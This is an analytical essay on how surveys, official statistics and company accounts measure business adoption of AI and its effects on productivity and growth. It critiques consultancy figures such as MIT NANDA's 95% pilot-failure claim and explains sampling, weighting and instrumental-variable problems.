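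### Who answered and who paid

People who know and like a technology are easier to recruit for a survey about it. Deloitte required its respondents to know about the technology, and O'Reilly surveyed its own customers. National statistical offices asked similar questions of samples drawn from all firms and found much lower rates of use.

Even well-informed respondents often lack measurements of AI's performance. 451 Research's *Survey reveals challenges measuring AI performance* (2019) looked at organisations that had not yet defined performance indicators for AI. The most common obstacle, which 38% named, was deciding what to measure.

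The sponsors also had a commercial interest in the subject. McKinsey, Deloitte and BCG all advise companies on AI, and O'Reilly sells training in it. BCG's announcement of the 2020 survey results also described its own AI consulting unit of more than 900 data scientists and engineers.

The sponsors of these surveys can benefit from reporting a low success rate for AI as well as a high one, because a low rate gives companies a reason to seek help. Shervin Khodabandeh, who co-led BCG's AI practice in North America and co-wrote its surveys, told Fortune that algorithms make up 10% of the effort in an AI project, the supporting technology 20%, and getting the organisation and its processes right the other 70%. Consultants sell help with that 70%. He may still be correct, since the theory of complementary assets implies much the same. Some results also went against the sponsors' interests. Ransbotham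 and colleagues found that only 12% of respondents who relied mainly on outsourcing had obtained value from AI.

Sponsors' interests probably influence the advice that comes with the numbers more than the numbers themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Expanding AI's Impact With Organizational Learning* reports that 20% of companies with the right data, technology, talent and strategy achieved significant financial benefits. The figure was 39% for those that had also built AI tools their staff wanted and could use. These results fit the theory, but the same person usually rated both the company's practices and its results. An enthusiast is likely to rate both highly, and a company already earning well from AI can afford better data and more training.

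### McKinsey's series up to 2026

McKinsey has repeated its survey for almost a decade, which makes it the best-known measure of AI's spread through business. Tinkoff and colleagues note that the survey's definition of AI use has changed three times.

| Year | What counted as use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI in a core part of the business or at scale | 20% |
| 2018 | At least one AI capability embedded in a process or product | 47% |
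| 2019 | As in 2018 | 58% |
| 2020 | AI adopted in at least one business function | 50% |
| 2023 | As in 2020 | 55% |
| 2024 (two surveys) | As in 2020 | 72%, then 78% |
| 2025 | Regular use of AI in at least one business function | 88% |
| 2026 | As in 2025 | 89% |

The jump from 20% to 47% is weak evidence of actual growth, because the 2017 survey used a stricter definition and went only to top executives, at 3,073 companies in ten countries. The fall in 2020 coincided with another change of definition. The rise from 55% to 78% between 2023 and 2024 is stronger evidence, because the definition stayed the same and generative AI had just become widely available.

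Changes in who responds can also distort the series, especially for single industries. McKinsey reported that retail's adoption rate rose 35 percentage points in one year, to 60% in 2019. Few industries change that fast, and the 2018 survey had only 46 retail respondents whose companies had piloted or embedded AI, so a different set of retailers could account for much of the rise.

The 2026 survey ran from 4 May to 8 June and had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. More than a third worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, though very few companies are that large. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns against reading the 89% as a count of firms. He compares it with an index from the payments company Ramp, which shows that 55.9% of the American businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The two figures cover different companies. They also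 measure different behaviour, since a firm can use AI without paying for it or pay for a tool that nobody uses.

The use of AI has grown faster than its reported financial benefits. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 44% of organisations using AI were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. But the share reporting any contribution to EBIT was about the same as in 2025, at 37%. The share of "high performers", respondents who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's EBIT to AI and describe its value as significant, was also about the same, at about 6%.

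Meanwhile, 80% of respondents who used AI in their own jobs said it had made them more productive. Both findings could be accurate, because time saved on drafting a report adds to profit only if the company uses it to sell more or spend less. But people misjudge their own productivity, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how much time anyone saved.

Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers had redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of other organisations. McKinsey treats this as a lesson for everyone else. But there were only 92 high performers, and McKinsey identified them by their own reports of success. Looking for what these companies have in common cannot show how many companies would succeed if they redesigned their workflows.

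The series also offers a rare check on executives' forecasts. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in the sample does not explain it. Most of those who expected cuts were wrong, at least about the timing. Forecasts of competitive advantage are harder to check than forecasts of headcount, but similar caution applies to the 2017 finding that 84% expected AI to give their company an advantage or sustain one.

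### The claim that 95% of generative AI pilots failed

In August 2025, newspapers and commentators repeated a claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, which came from a report carrying the MIT name. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) appeared as technology shares were falling.

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) states in its summary that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on generative AI. The report comes from Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and builds infrastructure for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

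The report's only data resembling this claim are about tools made for a specific task, such as analysing contracts. Of the organisations studied, 60% had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the figures were 80%, 50% and 40%.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) pointed out that 80% of the organisations had never piloted a task-specific tool, so they could not have failed at it. On his reading, 5 out of every 20 organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, a rate of 25%. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, thought the chart too unclear to show whether the 5% referred to all organisations or only to those with pilots. Wiblin's reading is better supported, because Challapally and colleagues calculated that about 83% of chatbot pilots led to implementation, which is roughly 40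 divided by 50. The same calculation for task-specific tools gives 25%.

The claim of "zero return" is a separate mistake. To count as a success, a tool had to have what users or executives described as a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool could miss this standard and still bring some return, as Kevin Werbach, a Wharton business school professor, observed in a comment quoted by Raynovich. The report's appendix defines success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable indicators, and says returns were measured six months after the pilot. The report acknowledges that six months may be too short for complex systems. Wiblin overstates the tools' success when he concludes that a quarter of custom tools quickly turned a profit, because a remark about higher productivity was enough to qualify.

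The sample was also very small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations that gave interviews, it represents two or three of them. With three successes in a random sample of 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%, and this sample was not random. Coverage in Fortune (2025) made the sample seem larger, describing 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, far more than the report lists.

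NANDA's researchers also had a stake in their conclusion that most tools fail because they do not remember feedback or adapt to a company's work. They recommended agents that do both, and named NANDA among the frameworks that would support such agents. According to Wiblin, all four authors were working on agent technology. Their respondents, however, had rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most frequent barrier.

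The report also contains more favourable evidence, which received far less attention. Workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, and some organisations had saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts for outsourced customer service and document processing. These cases are anonymous, so nobody outside the project can check them. Raynovich countered the 95% figure with a database of more than 130 companies that had reported benefits from AI, but he acknowledged that it was a collection of successes. It shows that gains are possible but cannot be used to estimate the failure rate.

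Two months later, *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst, 2025), the third annual survey by Wharton Human-AI Research and the consultancy GBK Collective, seemed to show the opposite. Its headline finding was that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, compared this figure with NANDA's 95%. A company that earns back $1.05 for every dollar it spends has a positive return, but few executives would call the effect marked, so it could count as a success in the Wharton survey and as a failure in NANDA's.

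## Official statistics on how many firms use AI

National statistical offices design their surveys to represent every employer above some minimum size, including the cafés, builders and dental practices that consultants rarely question. In the first large American survey of this kind, fewer than 6% of firms used AI in 2017, while McKinsey's figure for early 2018 was 47%.

### The Annual Business Survey of 2018

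In June 2018 the US Census Bureau sent its new Annual Business Survey to about 850,000 firms, asking which technologies they had used in 2017 to produce goods or services. The law requires firms to reply, and 69% did. For each listed technology, firms could answer that they did not use it, were testing it, or used it in up to 5%, 5% to 25%, or more than 25% of production. They could also answer "Don't know". Researchers later classed five of the technologies as AI: machine learning, machine vision, voice recognition, natural language processing (software that handles ordinary language) and automated guided vehicles, such as driverless carts in a warehouse.

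*AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that 5.8% of firms used at least one of the five AI technologies, and 2.2% used AI in more than a quarter of their production. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) found that 2.9% of firms used machine learning and another 0.7% were testing it, so no large group of firms was about to start using it.

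With so many replies, random error was tiny, but missing answers affected the estimate. About 45,000 firms skipped the technology questions, and tens of thousands more answered "Don't know", perhaps because a financial analyst usually filled in the form. Zolas and colleagues found that 4.5% of firms used AI when they left these firms out, and 6.6% when they estimated the missing answers from each firm's size, industry, age and other characteristics.

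Some firms also seem to have misunderstood the questions. Machine learning was most common among makers of metalworking machinery, at 12.3%, and machine shops, at 11.6%. Some of these firms may have bought tools with learning software built in, but Zolas and colleagues suspected that others had misunderstood the word "machine". They discarded the answers about automated storage, which meant warehouse equipment, because many firms had apparently thought the question was about data. Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* that early voice recognition often relied on hand-written rules that few people would now call AI. These errors probably made the reported rates too high, so the true rate for machine learning was quite possibly well under 3%.

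### Counting firms and counting workers

Adoption rose steeply with firm size. Zolas and colleagues found that 5.3% of the smallest firms were using or testing AI, compared with 62.5% of firms with at least 10,000 workers. Most firms with more than 5,000 workers used some AI, and over a quarter of the largest used it intensively. As a result, McElheran and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of workers had an employer that used AI, three times the share of firms that used it. For machine learning alone, the figure was 8.5% of workers.

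These counts can differ widely, as a hypothetical economy of 1,000 firms shows. In it, 990 firms have 10 workers each and 10 have 1,000 each. Fifty of the small firms and six of the large ones use machine learning, which is 5.6% of all firms but 60% of large firms. Those 56 firms employ 6,500 of the economy's 19,900 workers, or 33%. The table also shows how each rate changes if more firms adopt.

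| | At the start | After the other 4 large firms adopt | After 100 more small firms adopt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | 5.6% | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Share of workers | 33% | 53% | 38% |
| Share of large firms | 60% | 100% | 60% |

If the remaining large firms adopt AI, the share of firms using it barely rises, even though those firms employ a fifth of the workforce. If 100 small firms adopt it instead, the share of firms using it nearly triples, but the share of workers at such firms rises by only five percentage points. A consultancy that got half its responses from large firms and half from small ones would report an adoption rate of about 33% before either change, even if everyone answered truthfully.

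The real American economy is similarly lopsided. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026), reports that firms with at least 250 workers are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. About 57% of firms have fewer than five workers. The private surveys of 2018 drew heavily on large companies, which helps explain why their adoption rates were higher than the Census Bureau's.

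Large firms are also more likely to count as adopters simply because a firm can answer yes if any part of it uses AI. Suppose every team of 10 people has a 1% chance of using machine learning, whatever its employer. A firm with one team then has a 1% chance of being an adopter, while a firm with 100 teams has a 63% chance. The larger firm's workers are no more likely to use the technology, but all 1,000 of them count as working for an adopter in an employment-weighted rate if one team uses it. The 18.2% is therefore an upper limit on the share of workers who used AI in 2017, and the true share was probably far smaller.

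For competitive advantage, the adoption rate among a firm's own rivals is the one that matters. A technology used by 6% of all firms can still be common among those rivals. A national retailer, for example, competes mainly with other large companies, and most of the very largest already used some AI in 2017. A small manufacturer that used AI well was in a better position to stand out, since few competitors of its size had it.

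### The Business Trends and Outlook Survey

In September 2023 the Census Bureau began asking about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample is about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups that each answer once every 12 weeks for a year. The Bureau asked whether each business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". That autumn, 3.8% of businesses had, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *How Many U.S. Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence?*.

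This is lower than the 5.8% for 2017, but the two surveys were too different for the drop to show that firms had abandoned AI. The earlier survey covered a whole year, while the new one covered a fortnight. The earlier survey also listed specific technologies instead of asking a single general question, and a list reminds people of software they might not think of as AI.

Allen reports that the rate then rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies an increase from just under 6% to just under 10%.

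On 17 November 2025 the Census Bureau replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions" in its question about AI use. The old wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, but it also excluded many substantial uses. A furniture maker that forecast its sales with machine learning, for example, could reasonably have answered no. Under the new wording the rate began at 17.3%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), by the consultancy Kent Applied. Most of the jump from just under 10% must come from the change in wording. Allen found that the change had the largest proportional effect in manufacturing, where the reported rate rose by 159%, compared with 47% in professional services. This makes sense because a law firm that drafts documents with AI is using it to produce its service, while a factory whose office staff do the same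 is not using it to produce goods.

The question has since stayed the same long enough for the figures to show real growth. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate for all firms at 19.8% in early May 2026, and by early October it was 24.6%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the data by firm size, averaging six surveys at a time. Among firms with at least 250 workers, the rate rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. Firms with one to four workers, where an owner can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, were at 23.3%. That was slightly above the rate for firms with five to nine, so adoption no longer rises steadily with size as it did in 2017.

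Firms have become fairly accurate at forecasting their own use of AI. The survey also asks whether a business expects to use AI within six months, and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis compared these answers with later use (TechInformed, 2026). In the third quarter of 2023, the answers implied that the share of firms using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by only 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI by the second quarter of 2026, and just over 21% were.

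The survey's main weakness is its response rate. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that only about 10% of businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026, when the Census Bureau added extra questions about AI. That still produced 117,000 responses but, as with O'Reilly's survey, a large sample does not help if the firms that reply differ from those that don't. The estimated trend in AI use is more reliable than the estimated level, as long as the kind of firm that replies stays much the same.

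### The switch to "Super Intelligence"

In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". From 19 October the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI.

In the first survey round with the new wording, 13.9% of businesses said they did not know whether they used AI, up from 9.6% in the previous round, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share that said yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and the share that said no fell from 65.8% to 61.9%.

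The new name is the most likely explanation for the uncertainty, though nobody has established that it was the cause. About a tenth of businesses had answered "do not know" in late 2025 as well, and a jump of more than four points in a sample of this size is unlikely to be chance. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so a shop owner who subscribes to a chatbot might well be unsure whether it counts. The Census Bureau also changed the examples in the question, which now include forecasting, pricing and marketing, and these could have prompted some firms to say yes.

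The small fall in "yes" answers is therefore poor evidence that firms stopped using AI. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share using it rose slightly, from 27.2% to 28.1%. That calculation assumes the undecided firms resemble the others, which may be false. A break in the series in October 2026 is unfortunate because the previous series was less than a year old.

### Whether adoption stalled in 2025

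In late November 2025 *The Economist* argued that business use of AI had stopped growing. Mint reprinted the article as *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. Its main evidence came from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The magazine estimated that the employment-weighted rate of AI use had recently fallen by one percentage point, to 11%, with a sharp fall among firms with more than 250 workers. It called this overall rate the share of Americans using AI at work, although the survey asks firms, not individuals.

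Other sources also suggested that AI use had stopped growing. One survey of workers found that 37% used generative AI at work in September 2025, down from 46% in June. In another, the share of working-age adults who used it at work every day was 12.1% in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. In Ramp's index, the share of American businesses paying for AI had levelled off at about 40%. Conversable Economist's *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* (2025) described this as unsurprising, because only 19% of respondents in one survey said AI had made them more productive in their daily tasks.

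Pixel Envy's *A Questionable A.I. Plateau*, a sceptical reply, objected that the measures were "all over the place". They mix firms with workers, and any use with daily use. Different measures can still strengthen a case when they point the same way, but two of these were weak. One showed a fall of nine percentage points in three months, which is implausibly fast for a change in working habits and more likely came from differences between the samples. The other, daily use, depends heavily on the starting month. Using the same tracker, Allen found that daily use at work rose by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025, to 12%. Any use of generative AI at work rose by nearly ten points over the same period, to 41%, with the fastest growth in the latest quarter.

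The Census Bureau data did show a slowdown. Allen also found that growth had slowed in the second quarter of 2025, and Willison's chart from that September shows the share of the largest firms using AI falling from about 14% in July to 12% in August. But these figures all came from the old question, which missed AI used in marketing, administration and other support work. The Census Bureau dropped that question before the article appeared, so nobody can check whether the fall continued.

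Later evidence counts strongly against a lasting stall. The rate for all American firms rose by 42% between November 2025 and October 2026, and the rate for large firms rose by about a third between February and October. Benaich reports that Ramp's figure had reached 55.9% by September 2026. Klement on Investing's *High hopes* (2026) reports that use in a panel of British firms rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% in January 2026, so British adoption was growing during the supposed plateau. The slowdown of 2025 now looks like a temporary pause at most. *The Economist* had itself noted that technologies spread in fits and starts, and that the spread of home computers slowed in the late 1980s before taking off again.

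The magazine's underlying concern was revenue, which adoption rates don't measure. It cited a JPMorgan estimate that AI companies would need revenue of about $650 billion a year to justify their planned investment, thirteen times the 2025 figure of about $50 billion. If a quarter of firms already use AI, the number of users can grow at most fourfold, so most of the increase would have to come from existing users spending far more.

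### European rates

Eurostat's survey of enterprises with at least 10 workers found that 20% used AI in 2025, up from 8% in 2023. The 2025 rate in Denmark was 42%. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports that the 2025 rate was also 20% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 52% among OECD firms with at least 250 workers.

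National figures for 2026 are considerably higher. Kosmo's *Immer mehr Firmen nutzen KI* (2026), citing Germany's national statistical office, reports that 37% of German firms with at least 10 workers used AI, up from 26% a year earlier. The rate was 33% for firms with 10 to 49 workers and 73% for those with at least 250. The overall rate rose by almost the same proportion as in the United States, so the American growth is less likely to be a quirk of one survey.

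German firms appear much more likely to use AI than American ones, since only about 41% of large American firms said they used it in October 2026. Much of this gap may come from the survey questions. European statistical offices ask about a list of uses, such as analysing text or recognising speech, while the American survey asks one general question about the past two weeks. The same difference in questions probably explains why the American rate appeared to fall between 2017 and 2023.

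### What the firms that say yes are doing

Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. From answers to the extra questions the Census Bureau asked from November 2025, Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI did so in no more than three business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of firms using AI), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and the sourcing of supplies were among the least common. Two-thirds of firms using AI said it only helped workers with their tasks and did not replace any tasks or create new ones.

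The main question misses some AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function in that period, but workers used it for their tasks at 23% of firms. A firm whose accountant rewrites letters with a chatbot may not be counted in the 18% if the person completing the form does not regard that as the firm's use. Writing and editing was by far the most common task, at 85% of the firms whose workers used generative AI.

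The growth in official rates since 2023 has therefore come mostly from uses other than the predictive machine learning that executives had in mind in 2017. In 2026, 31% of Czech firms used AI to generate text, code or speech, but only 8% used machine learning or deep learning to analyse data, according to Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI*. Judging by the Czech figures, firms that use their own data to forecast demand or equipment failures are still a small minority.

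### Why executives report much higher rates

Between November 2025 and January 2026, central banks and universities asked senior executives in four countries the same questions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of the nearly 6,000 firms used AI. The rates were 78% in the United States, 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia (@IT, *AIで生産性は上がらない？*, 2026).

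The American figure of 78% is more than four times the Census Bureau's rate for the same months. Allen thought the main reason was probably that the 78% is weighted by employment and comes from a sample with many more large firms. The table compares the 78% with other American estimates from about the same time.

| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey of businesses | Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% |
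| The same survey, weighted by employment | Workers whose employer does so | 32% |
| Survey of individuals | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of senior executives, weighted by employment | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* supplied the 32% figure a month after Allen's note. Weighting therefore explains only 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest rates. Most of the rest must come from who answers and what they think counts as use. A chief executive may know about projects that a clerk filling in a government form does not. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their company uses AI, as Allen points out. The Census Bureau's figure is probably too low as a measure of any use at all, because 41% of workers cannot be using AI at work if only 32% work for firms where anyone does. The 78% is better read as an upper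 limit on the share of workers whose employer uses any AI.

More than 90% of the same executives said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed productivity, which Yotzov and colleagues defined as sales per employee. The average productivity gain was 0.29%, according to @IT. Executives were well placed to know about AI projects at their firms and had some reason to exaggerate the benefits, so their answers are good evidence that large gains were rare.

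The result is less bleak for AI than it sounds, for three reasons. If the 89% covers all the firms, it includes the 31% that did not use AI and could hardly have gained from it, and the share of users that saw no effect would be about 84%. Many firms had also started only recently, so the three years in the question include a long period before they used AI. And their use was often light. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

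The executives expected much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, which Yotzov and colleagues calculate would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. 60% of the executives expected no effect on productivity, so the average gain comes entirely from a minority who expected large gains. McKinsey's respondents had been too quick to predict job cuts a year earlier, and these forecasts may also prove premature.

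## Company accounts: productivity, growth and market value

Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had not changed sales per employee at their firm. Researchers can check such answers against company accounts, which record sales, staff numbers, costs and profits regardless of what managers attribute to AI. But accounts rarely show how much a firm uses AI, so researchers have to measure that separately and match it to the accounts firm by firm.

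### Measuring AI use

Government surveys ask firms directly, but confusing questions can produce wrong answers, as they did in the American survey of 2018. Job adverts show which firms want people with AI skills, including firms that never manage to hire any. CVs show who works at a firm, but a firm that buys finished software may need few specialists. *AI, Productivity, Innovation* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) uses a database of the software that companies have installed at each site, which shows when and where a product arrived, though some products may go unused.

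*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* uses the annual reports that large American companies file with the stock-market regulator. The researchers extracted the paragraphs that mention AI and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to the company's strategy and financial performance). Industries with higher average scores also tend to have higher adoption rates in the Census Bureau's data.

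Different measures of AI use can give different results for the same company. Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, scored 1 in every year from 2016 to 2025. Yet *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024), which identified AI users from CVs and job adverts, describes how Caterpillar used AI to manage its inventory and make its machines safer. A study that relied on annual reports would count Caterpillar as a non-user. Such mistakes tend to hide AI's effects, good or bad, because they put AI users in the comparison group.

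### How selection misleads

Firms that adopt AI are often stronger to begin with, and McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, show how much this can distort estimates of AI's effect. They combined each plant's answers to a mandatory 2021 survey of American factories into an index of AI use, then estimated the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in the index, roughly the typical distance between a plant and the average. The estimate changed as they controlled for more of the other differences between plants.

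| What the comparison allows for | Result for plants that used more AI |
|---|---|
| Other data tools and computer equipment | Clearly higher value added |
| Also size and industry | No clear difference |
| Also management, age and organisation | Slightly lower, but chance could explain it |
| Also buildings and machinery | Productivity 1.33% lower per standard deviation |

The first result mostly reflects plant size, since large plants produce more and also use more AI. On its own, it doesn't show that AI was making factories better.

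These controls only account for differences that appear in the data. Comparing each firm with itself in earlier years also removes the influence of anything about the firm that stays the same, such as its location. But if a new chief executive introduces AI and makes other improvements at the same time, this comparison cannot separate their effects.

Another method uses an instrument, which is something that makes some firms more likely to use AI but has no other connection with their results. An ideal instrument would be a lottery in which a government offered the winning firms free AI training. Suppose the share of firms that went on to use AI was 10 percentage points higher among winners than losers, and the winners' average sales were 1% higher. AI must then have raised sales by about 10% at the firms that used it because of the training, since the other winners would have behaved the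 same without it. The calculation also magnifies errors. If the training raised average sales by 1% for a reason unrelated to AI, the estimate would still be 10%, even though AI had no effect.

Firms that adopt AI seem to differ from other firms more in size and organisation than in earlier productivity. Babina and colleagues found that companies with higher sales and more cash in 2010 later hired more AI staff, but that productivity and price markups did not predict this hiring. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that size and structured management predicted AI use in factories, but that earlier productivity did not.

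*AI Adoption in America*, the study of the 2018 government survey, found that fast-growing start-ups were especially likely to use AI in production. Because the survey measured AI use only once, it can't show whether AI helped these firms grow, growth paid for the AI, or ambitious founders pursued both.

### Faster growth in listed companies

The study by Babina and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to answer this question for the years before 2018. They wanted to identify people who worked with AI without deciding in advance which skills counted, so they started with 180 million American job adverts, which together list about 15,000 skills. For each skill, they calculated the share of the adverts requiring it that also mentioned AI or one of its main branches, such as machine learning. The share was 90% for TensorFlow, software for building machine learning models, and 0.3% for Microsoft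 Office.

They then searched 535 million CVs for the 67 terms most closely connected to AI. They counted a person as an AI worker if one of these terms appeared in the job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from about the same time. AI workers made up only 0.04% of the staff of listed American companies in 2007 and 0.29% in 2018. At the median company, the share did not rise between 2010 and 2018, so the results depend on a minority of companies that made a serious effort to hire AI staff.

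The main comparison covers 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector and adjusts for each company's industry and for its size, age, cash and location in 2010. Companies whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more grew their sales by an extra 19.5% over the eight years, their employment by 18.1% and their market value by 22.3%. The extra sales growth is about two percentage points a year. The tenth of companies that invested most in AI staff increased their sales by 54% more than the rest.

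The timing suggests that AI hiring led to growth and not the reverse. Companies that hired AI staff had not been growing faster than others beforehand. Their sales pulled ahead two to three years after the hiring and were still higher five years after it.

Babina and colleagues also used an instrument based on where companies already recruited scientists and engineers. Some universities were strong in AI research well before businesses took much interest in it around 2012, and companies that already recruited from them found it easier to hire AI specialists once demand rose. With this instrument and the full set of controls, the estimated effects are 32% for sales, 33% for employment and 36% for market value. The margins of error are wide, so these figures do not contradict the smaller estimates.

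Companies with links to AI-strong universities may also have got better graduates of other kinds, so Babina and colleagues controlled for links to universities that were strong in computer science generally and to the ten highest-ranked universities. They also checked that companies with links to AI-strong universities had not grown unusually fast before 2010. Some doubt remains, but this is good evidence that AI expertise helped large companies grow. It does not show what a company would gain from hiring AI staff and changing nothing else, because the companies that grew also spent more on other things.

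The gains varied widely with company size. Among the smallest third of companies in each sector, hiring AI staff had no visible effect on sales once the controls were in place. The extra growth was 18% in the middle third and 20% in the largest third. Babina and colleagues think large companies benefited more because they had more data. Even the smallest third consisted of listed companies, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary small businesses.

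### The missing productivity gain

Sales and employment grew by nearly the same amount, so sales per worker barely changed. The estimated difference was 1.3%, and chance could easily explain it. Total factor productivity, which compares output with both labour and capital, did not improve either, and operating costs rose about as fast as sales.

Babina and colleagues conclude that companies used AI mainly to develop products. Companies that invested more in AI staff registered about 13% more trademarks and obtained about 23% more product patents, but no more patents on production processes. One of their examples is JPMorgan, which built an AI platform that carries out trades faster and more cheaply. Morse and Nain (2026) also find faster growth in companies whose innovations incorporate AI, but they attribute it to new processes as well as new products.

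Some of the value may have gone to customers, through better products or lower prices, without raising sales per worker. Babina and colleagues looked for price cuts by checking markups, the ratio of price to cost, and found no change. Prices may still have fallen, because a company that cuts its prices in proportion to its costs keeps the same markup.

### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered another explanation in 2021. A general-purpose technology pays off only after a firm has built things that accounts mostly leave out, such as usable data, trained staff and redesigned processes. While employees are building them, the firm appears to produce less with the same workforce. Later, it appears to produce more without any added inputs. Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly tracing a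 J over time.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells €10 million of services a year. For two years, ten employees stop serving customers to build data systems, and sales fall to €9 million a year. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new systems raise sales to €10.6 million. In the last column of the table, the systems count as output, valued at the sales the firm gave up to build them.

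| Year | Sales | Sales per employee | Output per employee, including the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | €10.0 million | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| 1 | €9.0 million | €90,000 | €100,000 |
| 2 | €9.0 million | €90,000 | €100,000 |
| 3 onwards | €10.6 million | €106,000 | €106,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, although everyone is producing something useful. The later rise overstates the true gain. If renting similar systems would cost €400,000 a year, only €200,000 of the extra €600,000 is a gain in productivity, and the rest is a return on what the firm built. The firm gives up €2 million of sales in the first two years and does not earn it back until the sixth, so a study that ended in the fourth year would find that the project had cost more than it brought in.

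The J-curve can also serve as an excuse, because anyone disappointed by a technology can say that the rise is still to come, so a convincing test has to find both the fall and the rise. Babina and colleagues found that companies that hired AI staff between 2010 and 2014 had not become more productive by 2018. They also point out that sales grew within two or three years, whereas the theory predicts that firms give up output at first. These findings do not support the J-curve, but they do not refute it either, since the rise could take longer than four years.

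### The test on American manufacturers

McElheran and colleagues found more support for the J-curve in factories, although the fall in productivity they measured was partly real and not just a gap in the accounts. Plants that used more AI built up larger stocks of half-finished goods, which suggests work was no longer flowing smoothly. These plants also bought more industrial robots and cut staff. This was before generative AI reached the market, so the results concern uses such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting.

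The estimated fall in productivity depends heavily on the method. Productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation of AI use with the full set of controls, and about 44% lower with an instrumental variable. An April 2025 draft by McElheran and colleagues put the instrumental-variable estimate at around 60 percentage points. The difference is probably arithmetic, because the later estimate is a fall of 0.587 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to 44%.

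The instrument came from a question about barriers to using AI. About 12% of plant managers named a lack of AI expertise, and their plants used slightly less AI than the others. McElheran and colleagues assumed that a manager's answer was related to the plant's productivity only through its use of AI. They stress that the 44% applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, not to advanced plants that would have used AI anyway.

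Even for those plants, the figure deserves little weight. Plants that did not report the skills gap used only about 8% more AI. If that means 8% of a standard deviation, the productivity difference between the two groups was roughly 5%, and the calculation multiplied it by about twelve to estimate the effect of AI. Managers may report missing expertise only after looking seriously into AI, and those managers may also run better plants. If this alone made their plants 5% more productive, it would explain the whole difference, and the true effect of AI would be zero. McElheran and colleagues did adjust for management practices and workers' education. They also found no productivity difference in a group of plants where reporting a skills gap was unrelated to AI use, which is somewhat reassuring.

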